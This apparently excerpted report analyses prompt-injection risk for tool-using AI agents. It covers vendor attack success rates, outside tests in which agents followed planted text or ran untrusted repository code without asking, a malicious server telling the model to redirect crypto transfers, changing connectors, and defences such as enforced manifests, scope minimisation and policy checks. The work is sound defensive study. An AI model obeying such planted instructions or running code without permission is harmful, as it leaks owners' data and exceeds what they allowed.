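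Comparing rows is risky because the tests differ. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without the extra safeguards, far below the 31.5% for its successor Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker in the later test is a more plausible explanation than a fourfold increase in the model's vulnerability. OpenAI's figure covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapts to the model.

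The Decoder reports that the attacker's success rate on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which allows 15 attempts, fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. None of these rates describes Anthropic's newest model, because the company has since released Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses.

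Tests by outsiders are less reassuring. veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, asked the agent only to summarise a code repository that had a simple README. In some of the ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In others, it inspected the code and refused to run it, or Anthropic's safety classifiers intervened. veganmosfet thinks Fable 5 is probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which ran the code more reliably.

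In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor sells security services and designed the benchmark to find attacks that work, so the result shows that such attacks exist but not how common they are.

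The type of tool with the lowest rate of successful injections isn't necessarily the safest. Coding agents do well in Anthropic's tests, but they usually have a shell, so a single successful injection can do a lot of damage. A mailbox reader that can't send anything could be compromised far more often and do much less damage.

### Do better models make the inventory matter less?

The case for allowing risky combinations of tools has become much stronger during 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and finds this more exciting than its other test scores. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model follows one planted instruction in a thousand instead of one in three, the same tools are far less likely to cause a loss, and an owner can reasonably accept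 combinations that would have been reckless a year earlier.

The usual reply is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent with safeguards succeed in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, a hundred attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

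The formula can mislead because real attempts aren't independent. Starting from the computer-use figure of 17.8%, it predicts 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate took 200 attempts to reach that level. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others. Retrying still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate. It also takes very little effort when the attacker can get in through an email address or a public web page, although repeated failures give the owner a chance to notice.

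An attacker who doesn't care which agent they compromise doesn't need to try any of them twice. At a 0.5% success rate, one message sent to a thousand similar agents would compromise about five of them.

Attackers' ability to adapt is a better reason for caution than their ability to repeat attacks. A score of 0% across 129 scenarios means that the attacks in that test failed, but attackers can invent others. Johann Rehberger's successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode appeared the month after The Decoder's headline result for the same model. The two tests used different tools and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Attackers can also test attacks privately on the model they plan to target, as the researchers behind the memory attack did with an imitation agent. OpenAI treats injection as a long-term security problem for its browser, according to ITPro, and looks for new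 attacks itself so that it can respond quickly.

Newer models aren't always more cautious. OpenAI's robustness score for connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, meaning the share of known attacks that worked rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. On Xie and colleagues' paired-skill benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed 4.4% of the harmful sequences and GPT-5.5 completed 48.1%. An agent's level of risk can therefore change when the provider upgrades the model, even if its tools stay the same.

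More capable models may also make more of the closure reachable in practice. A model that is better at long tasks would be more likely to finish an unusual sequence of calls, if it followed the planted text. In the survey of 12,230 tools, the only attack that failed did so because it needed such a sequence. Owners also tend to connect a model they trust to more accounts and require fewer approvals, so each successful attack may do more damage even as attacks succeed less often.

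Better models therefore change how much an owner should worry about an outcome, but the tools still determine which outcomes are possible. A 0.5% risk might be acceptable for an assistant that can leak only a shopping list, but if the assistant can read a company's payroll and send email, the owner would do better to remove one of those abilities than to rely on the next model's score.

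## Permission manifests, and connectors that change after approval

Code analysis lets an owner work out what a finished tool can do. In a permission manifest, the publisher declares what the tool may use before anyone installs it. If something outside the tool blocks everything the manifest doesn't list, the owner can take some of the labels directly from the manifest. For example, a tool without network permission can't open a connection, whatever its code contains. Without that enforcement, the manifest is only a description, which may be wrong.

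### Who enforces the declaration

An Android app's manifest lists the permissions it requests, and the operating system checks them when the app tries to use something protected, such as the camera or the user's location. A browser extension has a similar file naming the sites and browser functions it may use. In both cases the publisher writes the list, but the operating system or browser enforces it.

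MCP has no equivalent. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), each server's developer decides how to check permissions. Some servers don't check at all, and many check once and then reuse the saved login for later calls.

MCP does let publishers attach four optional annotations to a tool:

| Annotation | What the publisher states | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
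| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something instead of only adding to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the agent can safely repeat the same call | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | Yes |

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and its list of changes doesn't mention annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

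The defaults are sensibly pessimistic, but according to Model Context Protocol, many servers omit the annotations, and the programs that run agents differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Annotations can also be false, so Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a program could use a flag it can't trust. The answer depends on who publishes the server. A company can base rules on annotations from servers it runs itself, but annotations from a stranger's server are only information.

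Even accurate annotations cover only part of the three labelling questions. `openWorldHint` suggests whether a tool can bring in strangers' text, and `readOnlyHint` indicates whether it can make changes. None of the four annotations identifies access to private data, and a correct read-only label on web fetch doesn't show that the tool is a sink. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity, which a Model Context Protocol interest group has been asked to consider along with five other proposals.

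Some files called manifests don't grant or restrict access. A plugin for Codex must include a `plugin.json` file that identifies the plugin, gives its version and points to its parts. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that those parts may include MCP servers and hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as before a tool call. The file helps a reviewer find everything in the package, but the access comes from each part's logins and settings.

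### Lessons from phones

Felt and colleagues found in 2011 that many Android apps requested permissions they did not use. In 2012 they found that most users paid little attention to the permission screen when installing an app, and that few understood it. Enforcement can't correct either problem, because the system allows an app every permission the user accepted, even if the list was too long and the user didn't read it.

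Wei and Xiong also cite early work on permission re-delegation, in which an app that lacks a permission gets another app that has it to act on its behalf. Agents have this problem too, because the model carries requests from one tool to another.

### AgentBound: enforced manifests for MCP servers

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) applied the Android design to MCP servers. Their manifest contains a short description and a list of abilities from a fixed vocabulary of 18, such as reading files, running system commands and making outgoing connections. They built the vocabulary by collecting 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matching each to Android permissions. They then removed abilities that only a phone needs, such as reading body sensors, and added some that desktop software needs, such as reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords).

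In simplified form, a manifest for the example assistant's file reader could look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Returns the text of a named file",
  "permissions": ["mcp.ac.filesystem.read"]
}
```

The permission covers reading files in general. When the server starts, the user narrows it to read-only access to a particular folder, here the owner's documents. If the agent later requests something outside the manifest, such as an environment variable, AgentBound stops the run.

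Narrowing permissions to specific folders and sites matters a great deal because most servers have the same general permissions. Of the manifests generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% included outgoing connections and 74.1% included reading files, so at least 57% included both. An owner who saw only these general permissions would have to label most servers as both readers of private data and sinks. A server that can read only one project folder and contact only one documentation site is much less dangerous.

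AgentBound enforces the limits by running each server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the folders and settings the user has granted. A firewall blocks all connections except those to approved addresses. The server's code needs no changes.

The container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall is active. During that time, a hostile installation script, like the one in the Cline attack, might be able to send out the contents of a granted folder.

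#### Generating the manifests

Few publishers would write manifests by hand for the thousands of existing servers, so Bühler and colleagues had language models do it. GPT-5-mini wrote five drafts for each server from its code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged them into one. Generating two manifests for each of the 296 servers, one with this vocabulary and one with Android's for comparison, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

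The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 answers. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, and 71 never replied. Of the other 25, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the accuracy figure is 17 out of the 21 who had decided. One developer objected that the server only contacted online services and didn't need to read local files.

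A more informative test compared the generated manifests for 48 servers with manifests that two of the researchers wrote themselves. The two sets matched on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%), and 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out an ability that the researcher had included.

The danger of such an omission depends on whether the manifest is enforced. With AgentBound running, the missing permission stops part of the server from working, and someone will probably notice. If an owner only reads the manifest to label an inventory, the inventory will lack an ability the server has, and the closure will be too small.

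#### What it blocks and what it costs

Bühler and colleagues tested 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight, failed to stop them in five, and stopped some in the last, which combined several attacks.

One of the blocked servers offers Google Maps searches. Its code looks harmless, but while running, it assembles a different address from a list of numbers and sends the user's requests there. The attack fails because the container is allowed to contact only Google's address.

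One server that AgentBound did not block tells the time, but its description instructs the model to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to the attacker's account. A separate wallet tool then makes the transfer through a service it is allowed to use, so each server stays within its manifest, as in permission re-delegation. AgentBound also missed an SQL injection because the server needed its database connection for ordinary work.

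The same limit applies to the example assistant. An enforced manifest could stop the file reader from sending anything out, but web fetch needs access to any public address. If planted text leads the model to read a document and then fetch a web address containing its contents, both tools still behave as declared. Enforced manifests make the labels of individual tools more reliable, but an owner still has to combine the labels.

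Containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and, on average, less than a thousandth of a second to each operation. The approvals may burden users more than these delays, because a user whose project folder changes from one task to the next must approve the new folder each time.

### Manifests and enforcement in 2026

*MAP* (2026) describes a system for controlling servers that query databases. The owner sets a limit on what each server may do, and the host computer blocks any database query that exceeds the limit before it leaves the machine. This limit is separate from the database login, so a server may be unable to use all the access its login grants. The researchers evaluated the system on 123 working servers.

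*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) addresses who vouches for a manifest. Before using a server, the agent's host program downloads the server's manifest and checks the signature. It refuses the server if the signer isn't on the owner's trusted list, if the signer's approval has expired, or if the server's security level is too low for the task. A manifest can also name the addresses for which it is valid, which prevents an impostor from reusing it on another server. A valid signature shows that a trusted party approved the manifest, but not that the server's code behaves as the manifest describes.

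*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest for a file server, including a version number and a time limit after which the permission lapses. For servers without a manifest, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) offers a program that infers abilities such as running commands or writing files, then recommends container settings that allow only what the server needs.

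### How OpenAI labels risky features and connectors

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which are warnings with no risk levels. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, they mark features with risks that current safeguards don't fully address, most often prompt injection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives internet access for Codex as an example. The settings page shows the warning next to the controls for choosing which domains the agent may contact.

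OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers the safeguards good enough. The label therefore reflects how likely harm is as well as what the feature can do, and a feature could lose the label while keeping all of its access. An owner shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that a tool isn't a sink.

The labels don't grade connector configurations. OpenAI does that separately, in its guidance for Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that closes many of the routes by which data could leave ChatGPT. With it on, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, and deep research and agent mode are off. In workspaces that a company manages, however, the setting doesn't automatically turn off connectors, which OpenAI calls apps. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives administrators these grades to help them choose:

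| Configuration | Risk |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing with an untrusted app | High |
| Writing with a trusted app, when an attacker might see the result | High |
| Writing with a trusted app, when only trusted people can see the result | Medium |
| Reading with a trusted app | Medium |
| Searching an index of company data that the administrator manages | Medium |

OpenAI's risk scale has no low grade. OpenAI is right to rate even reading from an untrusted app as high risk, because the request can carry private data to the app's publisher, as Rehberger's deep research test showed. The grades for write actions depend on who can see the result, which an administrator can't learn from the tool's name. OpenAI also warns that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", so an administrator still has to consider the approved apps together.

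### Six weeks of changes

A grade or manifest describes a connector at one moment. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). The connectors gained 1,686 tools. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained tools that can write, and twelve existing tools went from read-only to able to write.

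Dropbox changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds its own instructions for the model | No | Yes |

An administrator who approved the connector's eight tools in May had reviewed a third of the tools it offered by the end of June. PromptArmor says such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced an earlier set of new actions and asked administrators to review the scopes.

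PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. The headline rate of one change every nine minutes covers the whole catalogue and includes minor edits. The 21 connectors that gained their first write tools are under 1% of the sample. But the two directories together listed only 1,442 connectors in early May, so PromptArmor must have watched many of the 2,517 for less than six weeks. The share that changes over a full six weeks could be higher than 37%.

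If each connector had an independent 37% chance of changing within six weeks, someone with ten connectors would have about a 99% chance of at least one changing in that time.

The study also found that ChatGPT had added a field where connectors can supply general instructions in addition to their tool descriptions, which gives publishers a new way to influence the model. By the end of June, 283 connectors were using the field, most of them to explain how their tools work. Aleph's connector uses it to tell the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on, which could happen even when the publisher only wants bug reports and no attacker is involved.

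#### Changes behind the connector

Some changes wouldn't appear in any list of tools, such as a change to a second AI service that a connector calls. Many Claude connectors seem to call one. PromptArmor flagged 386 such tools across 189 connectors, about 5% of the 7,517 tools in the directory. The largest groups generate content (109 tools), search by meaning (85), and summarise or answer questions (81). Five of the 20 tools in the connector for Box, a file-storage service, are among those flagged, including ones that read documents to answer questions about them.

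The publisher can switch to a different model without changing the connector's tools, descriptions or scopes. Private documents could then go to a company in another country, or to one that keeps them for training. An owner can learn about the switch only from the publisher, for instance through a contract that requires notice of new data processors.

### Rerunning the derivation

An approval covers one version of a connector. Suppose the example assistant has only the calendar reader and a connector that reads files from online storage. It can read strangers' text (U) and private data (P), and the closure of {U, P} contains no leak. If the publisher adds a tool for sharing files with outsiders, as Google Drive's publisher did during the study, the set becomes {U, P, S}, where S is sending data out. A stranger's calendar invitation can now cause a leak, even though the owner has installed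 nothing new.

Different changes affect different steps of the derivation:

| Change | How many PromptArmor counted | What the owner should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | 1,686 tools | Label it and recompute the closure |
| Rewritten description | 1,127 tools | Read the new text for instructions to the model |
| Different inputs | 664 tools | Check what additional data the publisher receives |
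| New general instructions | 283 connectors | Read them, and check which other tools they mention |
| Wider permissions | 86 scopes | Relabel existing tools that use the same login |
| New server address | 50 connectors | Ask again who receives the data |

Wider permissions are easy to miss because the list of tools may stay the same. A tool that could search one folder may be able to search the whole account after its login gains a scope.

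#### Version pinning

Pinning a version means installing one release and keeping it until someone has reviewed the next. It works for servers that run on the owner's computer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it, and recommends pinning servers to audited versions.

Pinning delays security fixes until the owner's next review, and a pinned server can still change its behaviour if it loads code from the internet while running. A container that blocks unapproved addresses would help with the second problem. Most remote connectors can't be pinned, because the publisher decides which version runs.

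#### Comparing versions

For a remote connector, an owner can at least compare what the server declares:

1. At approval, save the full definition of every tool, including its description, inputs and annotations, along with the connector's instructions, scopes and address.
2. Whenever the agent's program fetches the list of tools again, compare it with the saved copy.
3. Withhold anything new or different from the model.
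4. Relabel what changed and recompute the closure before releasing it.

A program can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the text does, but it should also keep the full text so a reviewer can see what changed. It should use the same login each time, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to show different tools to logins with different scopes.

The specification says servers that support change notices should send one when their tools change, but since July only programs that have subscribed receive them. A hostile publisher has no reason to send any. One server in the AgentBound tests changed its description after the third call and told the model to look for API keys, so checking only at installation, or once a week, would not be enough.

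The comparison covers only declarations, so it misses the switch to another AI service and any new code behind an old description. A time limit on every approval, as in the manifest from *Clawed and Dangerous*, would require occasional review of connectors that appear unchanged.

#### Renewed consent

Chrome already disables an extension when an update requires permissions that trigger a new warning, and keeps it disabled until the user accepts them.

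OpenAI gives company administrators three settings for actions that an app gains later: enable all of them, enable only those that read, or disable them until an administrator reviews them. According to OpenAI, selecting both read and write actions for an app also turns on automatic approval of all its future actions by default, while selecting only read actions does so for future read actions. OpenAI adds that some apps don't support these controls.

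Approving only new read actions can still make a leak possible. If an agent can already read strangers' text and send email, a new tool that reads private files gives it the last ability it needs to leak them. Only the third setting, which disables new actions, lets an owner recompute the closure before the agent can use them.

Asking for consent after every change would repeat the mistake of early phone permission screens, because people who face hundreds of requests about small edits learn to click "accept". A program can do most of the checking. It could recompute the closure after each change and interrupt a person only if a new forbidden outcome has appeared, a tool's label is uncertain, or the connector has new text addressed to the model. It could then tell the person the consequence, for example that a calendar invitation can now cause the agent to share private files, which is easier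 to judge than a list of 16 new tools.

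## Giving an agent only the tools and scopes a task needs

Once an owner approves a connector, the agent can usually call it in every session, whether or not the task needs it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An attack or a mistake can then do only as much damage as those privileges allow.

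An agent's owner can limit which tools the program loads, which scopes the tools' logins carry, and which arguments a call may take. The table applies each limit to a different version of the example assistant, assuming that the owner wrote all the documents and that data can't leave through the chat window.

| Limit | Example | Forbidden outcomes removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | For preparing a meeting, load the calendar reader and file reader but not web fetch, memory or the shell | Leak, lasting influence, code execution | An invitation can still mislead the owner |
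| Scopes | With the calendar reader, file reader and memory loaded, let the calendar login show only when the owner is busy | Lasting influence | Strangers' text no longer arrives |
| Arguments | With the calendar reader, file reader and web fetch loaded, let web fetch open only one complete address | Leak | An invitation or the page can still mislead the owner |

The scope example works because Google Calendar has a scope that covers only availability and leaves out event titles and descriptions. Most scope limits achieve less. For example, restricting the file reader to one folder reduces what an attacker can steal but doesn't prevent theft.

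Some tool arguments are easier to restrict than others. A rule can require an exact web address, which leaves no room to add private data. But a note saved to memory is free text, and no simple rule can distinguish a false note from a true one.

An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, all common software for building agents, limit which tools an agent has but by default do not check whether each call's arguments are authorised. An agent that is allowed to make payments can therefore pay anyone unless the developer adds a check.

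### Choosing before the agent reads anything

For a job that repeats, such as a weekly report, a person can choose the tools and scopes by hand. Rules can set them for whole groups of users or tasks, and a model can predict what each new request needs. Noyan combines these methods in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The user's role limits which tools and scopes the agent can have, a classifier narrows them to the task, and company policy forbids certain combinations.

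*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would not be enough, because it could remove useful permissions and keep dangerous ones.

Whoever chooses the tools and scopes for a task has to do so before the agent reads untrusted text. Otherwise, an attacker can pick the tools by planting text that claims, for example, that the task requires the email-sending tool. CapScope, the system for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit.

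The request may not be trustworthy either. A user may paste in a stranger's message, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt can ask for broader access than the user intended. In the Cline attack, the prompt contained the title of a stranger's issue. If outsiders can start an agent, its owner should fix its set of tools when building it.

### Hiding tools until they are needed

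Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, published in June, describe a gate that decides at each step which tools the model can see. Every tool has a contract listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool also lists facts that must be established before anyone may use it, such as "recipient confirmed". The gate works in four steps:

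1. It searches for the lowest-scoring sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal.
2. It takes the next usable tools in that sequence.
3. It hides any risky tool that still lacks its authorising facts.
4. If this leaves nothing, it shows a trusted tool that can establish a missing fact. If no such tool exists, it asks for outside help.

The score of a sequence is

number of calls + λ × total risk,

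where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. A larger λ makes the gate accept a longer route to avoid a dangerous tool. If the user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget, `send_email` never appears. If the user asks for a reply, it appears only after the recipient is confirmed.

Iyer and Babu tested the gate on 182 simulated tasks with a catalogue of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before it was authorised. They used three versions of a planted instruction for each of these 80 tasks, making 240 attacks. The first agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could.

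| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that are usable now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Chosen by the gate, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

With λ = 0.5, no attack succeeded either, but only 89% of tasks were completed. The search tended to select risky shortcuts, which the gate then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

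Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon gave the same result as the simple program. The shortest-route filter allowed 25% of attacks on every model, and the gate allowed none. The models still completed every task that needed authorisation, using about 17% more tokens on average.

The zero follows from the design, because a model can't call a tool that the surrounding program withholds. So does the 25%, since 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu forced each model to choose a tool where the service allowed it, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily models are fooled. The tests do show that the gate can hide dangerous tools without blocking legitimate work, at least when someone has written accurate contracts for every tool. The researchers did not test the gate on a benchmark built by others.

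The gate fails if an attacker can forge an authorising fact. In a test where planted text could do this, the attack success rate returned to 25%. The gate also doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once the tool is visible. In the reply to Dana, `send_email` appears after the agent has read the incoming message, so planted text in that message could still change the address.

### Calculating the smallest scopes

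Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, published in December, let a model plan the tool calls but use ordinary software to choose the scopes. The agent starts with no permissions. For each plan, MiniScope looks up which scopes cover each call and solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if not. The selected scopes must together cover every planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits, such as listing or deleting messages. The user then approves any new scopes, and a checker that holds the real login blocks calls outside them.

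Choosing scopes by name would often go wrong. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`, despite its name. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes, three leading models of 2025 chose the best ones 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time.

By default, an extra "delete" operation has the same cost as an extra "list" operation, so an owner should give destructive operations a higher cost. The lowest-cost set may not be unique, a question that MiniScope leaves open, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

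Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to existing ChatGPT and Claude connectors and found six with broader scopes than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permit 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the connector only offered reading email. An attacker would still need a way to reach these operations, but a tool added later could use them without a new login.

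MiniScope added only 1–6% to running time. The evaluation measured permissions, delays and confirmations, but not how many attacks succeed. In an example attack, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted request to delete the email afterward. MiniScope prompts the user for permission to send and delete, the user refuses, and the task stops, so the email is not deleted but the reply is not sent either. If the user had already granted a scope for sending mail, MiniScope would not stop the agent from writing to the attacker.

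### Checking the arguments of each call

Rules about arguments can close that gap. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025, revised May 2026) describes a program that checks every call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading 20 messages and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a narrower rule permits posts only to that name. One of the 20 messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so the program that enforces the policy blocks the call.

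The difficult step is the update, because the new rules depend on text an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that planted text could loosen Progent's rules this way. In the May version, a solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, compares the calls allowed by the old policy P and the proposed policy P′. If

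A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls P allows, the new policy permits nothing extra and takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval. An attacker who fools the model therefore still has to get past the approver, who may be a person or an automatic rule.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an old model, on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. Even when Progent approved every update automatically, only 3.9% of the ASB attacks succeeded, compared with 70.3% without protection. The agents completed about as many tasks as before on both collections. For AgentDojo, the researchers also compared several ways of approving updates:

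| Progent setting | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Every update approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the policy written before the agent read anything. Only 6% of updates needed approval. A simpler defence let more attacks through and blocked more useful work, because it either allowed a tool with any arguments or withheld it entirely.

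When testing Progent on AgentDojo, the researchers always allowed tools they considered read-only and harmless. Copying this rule can be risky, because web fetch is read-only but can still send data out. Progent also can't prevent harm from calls the task requires, such as buying the attacker's product from among several valid choices, or from a misleading answer in the chat.

### One set of rules for a session

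A company may also want limits that apply to every task. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, Microsoft, July 2026) describes a system that gives each tool a policy and combines the policies before a session starts. Each policy states how sensitive the tool's data may be, whether that data may leave the company, whether the tool sends data outside, where on the network it may run and how long a session may last.

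The combined control set takes the strictest value of each. For sensitivity C, permitted network zones Z and maximum duration T, this means

C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ), Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ, T = min(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Adding a tool can tighten these limits but never loosen them. The program rejects the session if the limits conflict, such as when the tools have no network zone in common. This can happen with three tools even when every pair shares a zone, so the program has to check all the tools together.

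The four sensitivity levels are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. A planning tool cleared for Internal data can't join a session with a Confidential file reader, even if neither sends anything out. Taint mode allows this pair, but treats everything in the session as Confidential from then on. Both modes reject the combination of the file reader and a web tool.

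The system also checks the data an agent actually reads. If an agent opens salary records and then tries to upload a file to an outside service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this check with three examples. They measured only how often the first check rejects combinations of 16 sample policies.

| Combination | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
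|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These rates show how restrictive the system can be. The email policy conflicts with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent couldn't look up a document and email it to a colleague in one session. The rates depend on the sample policies and don't measure how many attacks the system stops.

Some sample labels are also questionable. The shell's policy marks it as sending nothing outside, so taint mode allows it alongside the file reader. This is safe only if something else blocks the shell's network access. Because the levels describe how secret the text is rather than who wrote it, taint mode also lets an agent read a company wiki and write files, even if someone has planted instructions in the wiki.

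### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies a simpler version of the same idea to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June. It removes features that could carry data out, such as live browsing and agent mode, regardless of what each task needs. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis, and blocks network access for code written in its Canvas editor. On personal accounts, it blocks app actions that conflict with these protections.

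These limits stop the last stage of data theft, when the data leaves. According to OpenAI, planted instructions can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and affect the answer. Willison (2026) welcomed that the limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

The setting leaves several routes open to attackers. It doesn't change memory, so planted text could still influence later sessions, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access. Company administrators can enable apps that read or send data, and personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat.

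A feature not listed as a tool can also reopen a way for data to leave. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point Research had bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's previews of web pages written in code blocks. The preview ran in a sandbox, but pop-up windows could escape from it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

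### What least privilege costs

Sometimes it only becomes clear during a task which tools the agent needs. Nobody could know from the request about Alice's email that it would require Slack. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. This keeps the agent useful, but if the agent has already read untrusted text, an attacker may have prompted the request for more access.

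Frequent confirmation prompts also tire users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that 18–60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits. Asking about whole scopes instead of single operations cut confirmations by a factor of four for one simulated user. The study involved no real users. The low refusal rate in the Claude Code test suggests many people would approve a dangerous request anyway. A prompt that appears in 6% of updates, as with Progent, is more likely to get attention.

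Least privilege can't remove an ability that the task needs. An agent that pays invoices has to read suppliers' messages, consult private records and move money, so it has all three properties in the Rule of Two. The owner can still reduce the risk by limiting the payment tool's arguments to bank accounts already on file and the amount of a matching order. An attacker could then at most trigger a payment to a known supplier, unless the agent can also edit the list of accounts.

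### Splitting a task between agents

An operator can also divide such a task so that no single agent has every dangerous ability. One agent reads the suppliers' messages but can't see the records or make payments. A second agent can do both but never reads the messages. Schneider and colleagues similarly advise operators to break up a long workflow if its combined control set is too strict.

The agents still have to exchange information, and if the reading agent sends a free-text summary, the summary can carry a planted instruction, as happened in Alhindi's team of payment agents. The summary therefore counts as an untrusted source in the closure calculation, and the second agent regains the ability that the split was supposed to remove.

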